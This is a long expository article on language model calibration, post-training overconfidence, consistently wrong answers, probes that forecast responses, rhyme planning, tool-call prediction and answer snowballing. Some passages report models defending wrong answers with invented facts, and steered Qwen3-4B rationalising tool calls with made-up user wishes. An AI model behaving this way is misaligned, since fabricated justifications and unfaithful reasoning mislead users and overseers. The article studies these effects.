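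On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the answer letter taken from the first token disagreed with the written answer on 51% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. For three Mistral models, they disagreed on 9% to 15%. On survey questions about public issues, disagreement reached 66%. Grading by first token also understated the models' accuracy. The smallest Llama 2 scored 34.9% on MMLU by first token and 41.0% by its written answers.

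Suppose a response starts with "Sure" with probability 0.95, with "C" at 0.03 and with "A" at 0.01. The first-token method picks C, even if nearly every response that starts with "Sure" goes on to choose A. The letter probabilities reflect only the few responses that start with a letter. Refusals widen the gap between the first-token answer and the written answer, especially on sensitive survey questions.

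The letter probabilities are also easy to change. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", C became the most probable letter for the largest Llama 2 model about 85% of the time, while its written answers remained more evenly spread. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the disagreement between the most probable letter and the written answer for most of them, but didn't remove it. So this disagreement isn't evidence that a model had settled on C and then changed its answer. For most chat models, the distribution over complete responses is the one that matters.

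### Why training on text could produce calibrated answers

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Nakkiran and colleagues measure calibration over complete responses. They call a model semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence (the share of its responses that give its most frequent answer) matches how often that answer is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models become calibrated in training because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. This formula doesn't include answer classes or confidence, so calibration is not an obvious result of minimising it.

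Take a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Now multiply the probability of every wording in its top answer class by 6/7, and the probability of every other response by 4/3. The top class falls from 70% to 60% and the rest rises from 30% to 40%. On the 60% of questions where the top class was right, the loss goes up by ln(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40% it goes down by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

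$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023$$

so the adjusted model is better at predicting the text. The adjustment used only the model's confidence, and it required no information about which particular answers were wrong.

The same calculation works for any confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$. Add a number $\tau$ to the log-probability of every wording in the top class, and rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to one. The average loss changes by

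$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this curve is $c - a$. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small reduction of the top class lowers the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a small increase does. When the two are equal, every change makes the loss worse. (In the example above, $\tau$ is about −0.44.)

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over its answer classes exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They also prove that a model is nearly calibrated exactly when such adjustments can lower its loss only slightly. Both results hold for any way of sorting responses into classes.

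The theorem doesn't establish whether real models have reached that point. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training a base model makes every improvement the model could easily learn. This is plausible, since it doesn't require training to find the best possible model and earlier theoretical work proved a similar but weaker statement, but it remains a conjecture for actual language models.

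It also has to be true that the adjustment is easy to learn, which is less obvious than it sounds. A model can't change the probability of an answer class directly. It writes one token at a time, so it has to change the probabilities of individual tokens in a way that adds up to the right change in the answer. Suppose a weak model, asked for the capital of Turkey, names Ankara in 70% of runs and Istanbul in the rest, and should reduce Ankara to 60%:

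| Opening | Probability | Runs that go on to name Ankara | Adjusted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ankara" | 0.50 | all | 0.43 |
| "The" | 0.30 | two in three | 0.30 |
| "Istanbul" | 0.20 | none | 0.27 |

The right probability for "The" depends on how often that opening leads to Ankara. The size of the total correction depends on the model's overall confidence, because a model that is overconfident at 70% may be well calibrated at 90%. To make the adjustment, the network must therefore estimate its own answer distribution before it writes the first token, and again as it continues.

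Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could compute the adjusted probabilities, given these estimates. It is again a conjecture that training would find this adjustment.

From these steps, they predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated on familiar kinds of question if it can easily learn to predict its own answer distribution from the question alone. They don't predict the converse. Good calibration is consistent with a model having such a forecast of its own answers, but doesn't prove it, because the model might be calibrated for some other reason.

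### Tests on base models and written reasoning

The theory makes three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Post-trained models needn't be, if their training used something other than cross-entropy loss. Writing out a chain of thought may break calibration even in base models, because the model often can't predict what answer its reasoning will lead to.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1. They prompted the models to answer with a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought.

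Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Their calibration was about the same whether they answered in a word or a sentence, as we would expect if calibration concerns the answer and not its wording. Model size also made little difference to calibration. Models with fewer than a billion parameters got far fewer answers right, but their confidence was correspondingly lower.

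With a chain of thought, the same base models became underconfident in mathematics. A model might reach the right answer in 60% of its attempts and spread the rest over many different mistakes. The right answer is then almost always the most common one, so accuracy is close to 100% while semantic confidence is only 60%. This miscalibration is harmless for a user who can sample many times. Post-trained models with a chain of thought were underconfident on the easier set of mathematics problems and overconfident on the harder one.

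The researchers also tested the proposed cause. They trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged) to produce the model's usual answers, in the same proportions, directly from the question. For the chain-of-thought prompts, this meant giving the final answer without the reasoning. They then measured how far the add-on's answer distribution was from the model's. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the two distributions were close and poorly calibrated where they were far apart.

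This is the most direct support for the theory, but it is fairly limited, covering five sizes of one model, three response styles and one set of mathematics problems, or 15 data points in all. Most of the badly predicted and badly calibrated points come from chain of thought, which could affect predictability and calibration for separate reasons. The result is still relevant to whether a model has information about its answer before giving it, because for direct answers, a small amount of training was enough to forecast the answer distribution well from the question alone.

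### What post-training does to calibration

Cross-entropy loss and reward favour different answer distributions. For the calibrated model described earlier, with answers at 70%, 20% and 10%, no other distribution does better on average under cross-entropy loss. But if the developer gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the model averages 0.54 points per response by sampling from this distribution, and would average 0.70 by giving its top answer every time. Reward therefore favours putting all the probability on one answer, even if the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks also score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer.

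The experiments mostly agree with this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base model with two versions of it, one fine-tuned on example responses and one trained further on pairs of better and worse responses, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The version fine-tuned on examples, which was trained with cross-entropy loss, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast for a small Qwen model trained in different ways on identical data, and found that reinforcement learning also worsened calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than fine-tuning on examples did, but left the models overconfident.

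Part of the damage may be that training sharpens the probabilities, as a lower temperature does. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. The training must therefore have preserved the original order and relative sizes of the probabilities reasonably well. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change can't repair.

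In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors in five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions. An error counted as confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models each made 38 to 104 such errors, and the post-trained models made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. The expected calibration error was 0.02 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.26 to 0.40 for the post-trained models.

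Those ratios overstate the effect of training on the weights. The base models saw example questions in the prompt, while the post-trained models got a chat format and scored 8 to 11 points lower on accuracy. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the pairs identical bare prompts, the increase was 4 to 14 times. They also measured confidence in a particular wording, so a model could look more confident because it had learned to phrase its answers in a standard way. But even a fourfold increase is hard to explain by phrasing alone.

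Post-training doesn't have to work like this. Huang and colleagues limited how far DPO can push apart the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, which removed up to 35% of the confident errors in one model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to decline factual questions it can't answer. Its confident errors fell during training, while its accuracy on questions it could answer stayed about the same. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) bases the reward on whether a response is correct and how well it agrees with the model's other responses, so training changes the answer frequencies themselves.

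### Commercial models in 2026

Companies rarely let outsiders see the full probabilities of their best models, but anyone can count answers. Wang, Xiao and colleagues, whose definition of calibration error appeared earlier, sampled 50 responses per question from five commercial models. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, Humanity's Last Exam of expert-level questions in many subjects, and PopQA of questions about mostly obscure people and things. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by calibration error:

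| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6%, 0.18 | 10.1%, 0.45 | 39.9%, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2%, 0.35 | 20.5%, 0.44 | 50.5%, 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9%, 0.17 | 15.1%, 0.52 | 50.8%, 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 22.9%, 0.35 | 6.9%, 0.58 | 40.9%, 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0%, 0.51 | 5.3%, 0.67 | 38.9%, 0.47 |

These errors are large and come from overconfidence. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most frequent answer made up about 84% of its responses on average, but was right on only 48% of the questions.

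A small part of such a gap can come from choosing the most frequent answer and measuring its share in the same samples. If two answers are equally likely, one will usually appear more often by luck in 50 samples, and its share will average about 56% instead of 50%. To avoid this bias in the table, the answer was chosen from one half of the samples and its share was measured in the other half. This correction changed the calibration error by at most about 0.02.

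The difficulty of the questions isn't a full explanation either. Nakkiran and colleagues also used SimpleQA, and the base models they tested were well calibrated on it because they gave scattered answers when they were likely to be wrong. Post-training is the most obvious possible explanation for the commercial models' results, but nobody outside the companies has access to the base versions needed for a comparison.

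*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it measures the confidence they state when asked, not how often they repeat an answer.

### Answers that are consistently wrong

Developers would like to use disagreement between responses as a warning sign. A popular measure is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. It sums over all answer classes, where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$:

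$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If every response gives the same answer, the entropy is zero, however many different wordings the model uses. If 70% of responses give one answer and 30% give another, the entropy is 0.61. If that 30% is instead spread evenly over thirty different answers, the entropy is 1.63. Semantic confidence is 70% in the last two cases, so entropy adds information about how scattered the alternatives are.

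This works for confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that change from run to run. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), it also generalizes to new questions. But the measure can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. A model that says Sydney in every run has an entropy of zero, the same as a model that says Canberra in every run. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes the same weakness in an older method that looks for contradictions between samples.

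*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors, and counts an error as one if all 15 sampled responses give the same wrong answer as greedy decoding. They are common among the confident errors of post-trained models. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more responses to the questions behind those errors, 68% of the errors recurred with the same false name or fact. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models, but only 0.51, close to chance, in the post-trained models.

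Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found much the same on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. Students in a university course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong in 36% of the cases where it did.

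In a smaller check on 48 questions with ten samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight samples on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rate for Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Claude model, was 20%. Ding calls this comparison exploratory, and there is too little data to rank the models.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their scientific content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all the orderings on only 56% of questions. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key.

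Checking an answer with a second company's model is less reliable than it seems. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as chance would predict. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text.

The theory of semantic calibration allows for a model's most frequent answer to be wrong. Cross-entropy loss trains a model to match the text it learns from. If most writers repeat a popular myth, a model that repeats it in most runs matches the text well, even though the myth is false. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't expect their result to hold on TruthfulQA, a test built from common human misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on that test, but with the true answer listed among the options.

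Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some confident errors. If it is 95% confident in its answer to each of 1,000 questions, it gets 50 of them wrong. Calibration describes the questions as a group, and the answer frequencies don't show which 50 answers are wrong.

Calibration also depends on which questions are grouped together. Suppose a model is 70% confident on 100 geography questions and gets 90 right, and is 70% confident on 100 chemistry questions and gets 50 right. It is perfectly calibrated over all 200 questions, but its confidence is far too high for chemistry and too low for geography. A model that is 60% confident on every question and gets 60% of them right is also calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

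## Reading the coming answer before the model writes

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration assumes that a base model can estimate its own answer distribution before it writes the first token. If it does, the estimate must be in the network's internal state at the end of the prompt, and researchers have looked for such forecasts there. The first token of the answer is always easy to find, because the last layer's state gives its probability, as when a model is about to reply with just "Canberra". Tests that look for text further ahead are more informative.

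*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to read upcoming tokens from a model's internal state, using GPT-J-6B, an open base model. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, GPT-J is about to write "New York City". The researchers copied its state at the last token of that text into a run on an unrelated prompt, and checked whether that run also produced "New" and then "York". Ordinary prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" recovered few of the upcoming tokens, so they trained an artificial prompt to recover more. With it, the run matched the second token of GPT-J's original continuation 48.4% of the time, the third 43.7% and the fourth 46.9%.

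These figures need a comparison because the run also received the tokens in between, and "York" often follows "New" anyway. Guessing the token after next from the preceding token alone was less than half as accurate. So a single state contained some information beyond the next token, most of it in the middle layers. But Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Finishing a name also requires looking only a very short way ahead.

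In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) traced how an answer develops from layer to layer. They found that on multiple-choice questions, the first half of the network moves the valid options to the top of the ranking and the second half chooses among them. They confirmed this by copying the model's internal state from a question with the options "positive" and "negative" into a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late layer.

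In answers several tokens long, the first token needed more layers than the rest. This may be because the network retrieves the whole fact before it writes the first token, or because the later tokens are easy to predict from the first.

### Computed for later, or useful anyway

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested two explanations for why a network trained to predict the next token would have information about later ones. Under "pre-caching", the network computes information that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. Under "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps predict the next token, and that information happens to be useful later too.

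Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later positions draw on earlier states through attention. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the loss on its prediction at position $j$. Training follows the gradient

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at one position to reduce errors at later positions. Wu and colleagues trained models without those terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but its training doesn't reward preparing information for later ones. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model, such preparation does little to improve prediction.

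The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers, and at some positions it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A small network can't compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed. Ordinary training produced this strategy even when only 1% of positions required the sum, which left about 90% of the sines unused. The trained network's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

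On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of using earlier text, which mostly supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size in a series of models up to 2.8 billion parameters. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, so we can't tell from these results how much a large model prepares.

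A probe might find "Canberra" in the state whether or not the network computed it for later use, so someone who only wants to read the coming answer doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The difference matters for the stronger claim that the model has a plan.

### Forecasting a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, moved from the next few tokens to whole responses. They recorded the state at the end of each prompt in four chat models and their base versions, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then let the model respond under greedy decoding, and trained probes to predict one feature of the response from the state:

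- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a mathematics problem
- which of four animals appears in a story
- which option the model picks after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question is right
- whether it correctly agrees or disagrees with a factual statement

The last two concern correctness, which a later section covers. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer, and using more than 128 hidden units never helped.

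The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. Predictions of the animal and the chosen option were well above chance in both kinds of model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) repeated the animal test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Their probes had F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama 3 8B, one of Dong and colleagues' models, and below 0.5 on most of the Qwen-3 models they tried. F1 combines a classifier's misses and false alarms, and guessing among four animals would score about 0.25.

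Dong and colleagues also compared how well they could predict response length and the animal in a story for models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models' responses were easier to predict within a family, such as Llama 2 or Qwen 2.5, but size was a poor guide to predictability across families.

They call what the probes detect "planning", and they took care to exclude one shortcut. If a model answers yes or no in the language of the question, a probe could distinguish "oui" from "yes" just by detecting French. So they asked the model to explain before answering, which keeps the first token from revealing the choice.

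But the prompt can also reveal a lot about the response. Anyone could predict, without looking inside the model, that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer response than a request for a synonym, or that a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a frog. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing. A stricter test would compare them with a text-only baseline, a second predictor that is given the words of the prompt but not the model's state. If the probes did no better than this baseline, they might only have learned which kinds of prompt lead to which kinds of response. The probes did work on new datasets of the same type, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the same links between prompts and responses could hold in those datasets too.

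Wu and colleagues also warn that probes need a baseline. In their sine task, they chose numbers for which the input had practically no linear relationship to the target, so a linear probe couldn't compute the target from the input itself. That is much harder to arrange with ordinary language. A predictor powerful enough to imitate the whole model could match any probe, so a text-only baseline tests only whether the answer is easier to read from the model's internal state than from the prompt.

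Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the models use the information that the probes find. They took pairs of story prompts that led to different animals and, at every layer, replaced the state at the last token of one prompt with the state from the other. If that state determined the animal, the story should then feature the other prompt's animal. That happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model. Usually the animal didn't change, presumably because the model could still draw on the opening of the original story through attention. The information might exist at several positions, in which case replacing one wouldn't be enough. Still, the result is good evidence that a probe can succeed at the end of the prompt even if the model's answer isn't determined there.

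### Planning a rhyme

The best evidence that a model prepares a particular word comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had "rabbit" ready before it started the second line, or improvised most of the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

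The researchers used an auxiliary network to break the model's activity down into 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one concept, such as the word "rabbit" or a particular rhyming sound. They traced the final word back to the newline between the two lines, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features.

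The researchers then changed those features and let the model write. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the rhyming sound. In another test, they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from a different poem, trying this at one position after another. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

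The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them made the model write a different transition that suited "habit". When the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. A line about rain that had ended with "enchanting us all" became "And all the world is wet and green."

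Changing the features changed the outcome several words later, which is much stronger evidence than a successful probe. But it doesn't show that the model had settled on one word. Two candidates were active at once, which is what we would expect if the state represents the likely endings and sampling determines which one appears. The same prompt also produces the same features in every run, so they don't represent a choice specific to one run, like the secret word in Hangman. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tools missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

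Hanna and Ameisen use these results to define planning more strictly. A model plans forward if something in its state causes it to produce a particular word later. It plans backward if the same thing also causes it to write a suitable lead-up to that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", information about Austin at the word "Texas" could cause the later answer, but the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. A simple factual answer may therefore involve forward planning without backward planning.

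In Qwen-3 models, a coming noun can influence the choice of article before it. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the noun that follows is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Features for the coming noun were active before the article. Turning them off made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger raised its probability in cases where the model had got it wrong.

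Smaller models could often work out the answer but didn't use it in time. When asked to complete a sentence about dogs leaving, they wrote "there are 1 dog", which has the right number but the wrong verb.

Couplets were harder for Qwen-3. The larger models started the second line with little planning, then drew on the first line's rhyming sound near the end. Replacing that sound with another produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. But the words before it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

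Other studies of open models disagree about how common rhyme planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both forward and backward planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted the coming rhyme best at the last word of the first line and at the newline. At the newline, the information appeared only in larger models.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the newline in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin added a word's feature at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, that word came first in the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the intervention affected only that token, and the rhyme at the end of the line didn't follow the added word.

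Jacopin could have been using the wrong features, so a further experiment on Gemma replaced the model's whole state at the newline instead. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the final word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. With the state from the other poem, Gemma wrote the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states did differ, so the newline carried some trace of the word before it, but Gemma didn't rely on that trace for the rhyme.

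The difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku is most likely due to model size, but it could also be because Jacopin's feature tools were much coarser than Anthropic's. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the original experiment in full.

### Predicting a tool call

*Therefore I am. I Think* covers a much longer span than the few words before a rhyme. It studies reasoning models that may write hundreds of tokens before they either call an outside tool or reply in text. The researchers trained linear probes to predict that decision from the model's state just before the first reasoning token. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of questions, When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.95 in three.

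The paper interprets this as a sign that the models decide first and think afterwards, but the prompts offer a simpler explanation. Each prompt lists the available tools. In When2Call the list can be empty, which makes a useful call impossible, and the BFCL set mixes questions whose tools fit the request with questions whose tools don't. A person could predict many of either model's decisions just by checking whether a suitable tool was listed. The main results don't include a text-only baseline, so we can't tell how much the model's state adds to what the prompt alone would predict.

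Even a probe that really did read the model's own inclination wouldn't show that the decision was fixed. Suppose a model calls a tool in 90% of runs on half of the prompts and in 10% of runs on the other half. A probe gives every prompt in the first half the same high score and every prompt in the second half the same low score. With one run per prompt, and with ties counted as half, its AUROC is

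$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

So an AUROC of 0.90 is possible even if one run in ten goes the other way on every prompt. If the proportions were 95% and 5%, the AUROC would be 0.95. Running each prompt many times would show whether the decision is fixed or only likely. Dong and colleagues, who used greedy decoding throughout, similarly suggest that their probes could learn to predict the distribution of responses over repeated runs.

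Steering tests whether the models respond to what the probe detects. The researchers used the difference between the average states before runs with and without a tool call, adding it to encourage a call and subtracting it to discourage one. Each figure here is the percentage of 100 decisions that flipped, with reasoning turned on. The strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they were 10, 20 and 30:

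| Model and questions | Direction | Lowest strength | Middle strength | Highest strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Encourage | 16% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Discourage | 10% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Encourage | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Discourage | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Encourage | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Discourage | 10% | 9% | 11% |
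| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Encourage | 29% | 52% | 79% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Discourage | 9% | 27% | 58% |

A control vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, flipped no decisions. This shows that the flips don't come from just any disturbance of the network, and suggests that few come from the random draw. The direction that separates the two kinds of run influences what the models do.

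How much it influences the model's decisions in normal operation is less clear. A strength of 1 would turn the average state before a text reply into the average state before a tool call. The lowest strength the researchers tried was 4, which flipped at most 16% of decisions.

Another problem is that the researchers took the vector from the state before the reasoning but applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. A flip could therefore result from a push in the middle of the reasoning, not from a change to an early decision. Qwen3-4B was indeed harder to flip without reasoning. At strength 12, its flip rates were 18% to 29%, compared with 26% to 62% with reasoning on. Changing the state only at the end of the prompt, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the story animals, would be a cleaner test.

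What the direction represents is also uncertain. It might be an intention to call a tool, or an assessment that a suitable tool is available, which then leads to the decision. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play music. Under steering, it mentions in its reasoning that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then treats the tool as an answer to the request and sets the volume to 100. Steering could have produced this result by making the tool seem more suitable.

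In its written reasoning, the model usually justified the new choice. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as judges, comparing the steered responses with the originals and sorting the differences into categories. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, default values or wishes that the user hadn't expressed. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering discouraged a call, the main change was longer hesitation in 18 of the 27 flips on which the judges agreed.

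So written reasoning can rationalise a choice that has another cause. But these runs were artificially disturbed, and they don't show how often this happens in normal runs. In undisturbed runs, the probe's forecast before the reasoning matched its forecast at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the early forecast was wrong or the model changed its choice as it wrote.

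## When the answer settles while the model writes

If a model's answer isn't settled by the end of the prompt, it must settle during the response. The simplest case is a response that gives the answer first and then explains it, because the explanation comes too late to change the answer.

### Answers that come before the reasons

Chat models in 2023 usually answered a yes-or-no question with "Yes" or "No" and then gave reasons. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens when that first word is wrong. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT) whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. They also asked 500 questions about whether any US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and 500 about whether a list of flights connected two cities. The right answer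 to every senator and flight question was no.

Under greedy decoding, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 96% of GPT-4's responses and 98% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 got only 17% of the questions right and GPT-3.5 got 40%. Both models backed up their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked about the false claims in a new conversation, however, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%.

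Zhang, Press and colleagues call this snowballing. Once the wrong answer is in the text, the model continues with claims that fit it. They chose these questions because, if standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, a single pass through a fixed number of layers can't solve large cases, so the first word had to be partly a guess. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt removed the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Raising the temperature made little difference.

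Accuracy was very low partly because every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to answer "No" on primes would fail nearly all of them. The same tendency would make it look good at rejecting false factors later. But it can't explain the results on senators and flights, where the models first said yes and then rejected their own evidence. A more important limitation is that the researchers never changed the first word to see whether the explanation changed with it.

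Both models are long out of date, but newer evidence shows a similar pattern. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) checks long factual responses from Qwen3 models claim by claim. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of this happens because models know little about certain topics, and the factor fell to between 1.08 and 1.71 in responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The remaining effect doesn't prove that one false claim causes the next, because a model might know a scientist's career well and their childhood badly, and its errors would then cluster anyway.

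Whether a model answers or explains first also affects the opinions it gives. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three small models about affordable housing. When a model chose first and explained afterwards, its choice matched the one it gave without any explanation in 96% of cases for Qwen, 79% for Phi and 99% for Gemma. When the explanation came first, the match fell to 79%, 70% and 65%. So explaining first changed many of Qwen's and Gemma's choices. The effect on Phi is less clear, because asking it to explain afterwards also changed about a fifth of its choices.

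### Single tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, ran the kind of test that the snowballing study lacked. They had GPT-3.5 write a response with its reasoning, then went back to every token in it. At each position they took the alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution for the position as a whole is

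$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before that position. A forking token is one whose replacement by a likely alternative leads to very different final answers.

For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from the first part of the response most often ended with Robin Tunney, the correct answer. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and after that almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" completely changed the final answers. Measuring the model's confidence would give about 40% at the start of this response and nearly 100% at the end.

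Other forks came at tokens that seem irrelevant to the answer. In one mathematics problem, the leading answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in $o_t$, with 30 examples of each task:

| Task | Responses with at least one abrupt change |
| --- | --- |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
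| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% |
| School mathematics problems | 27% |
| Choosing a story's ending | 7% |
| Keeping track of a flipped coin | 0% |

On every task but one, most responses had no abrupt change, and usually one answer stayed likely from beginning to end.

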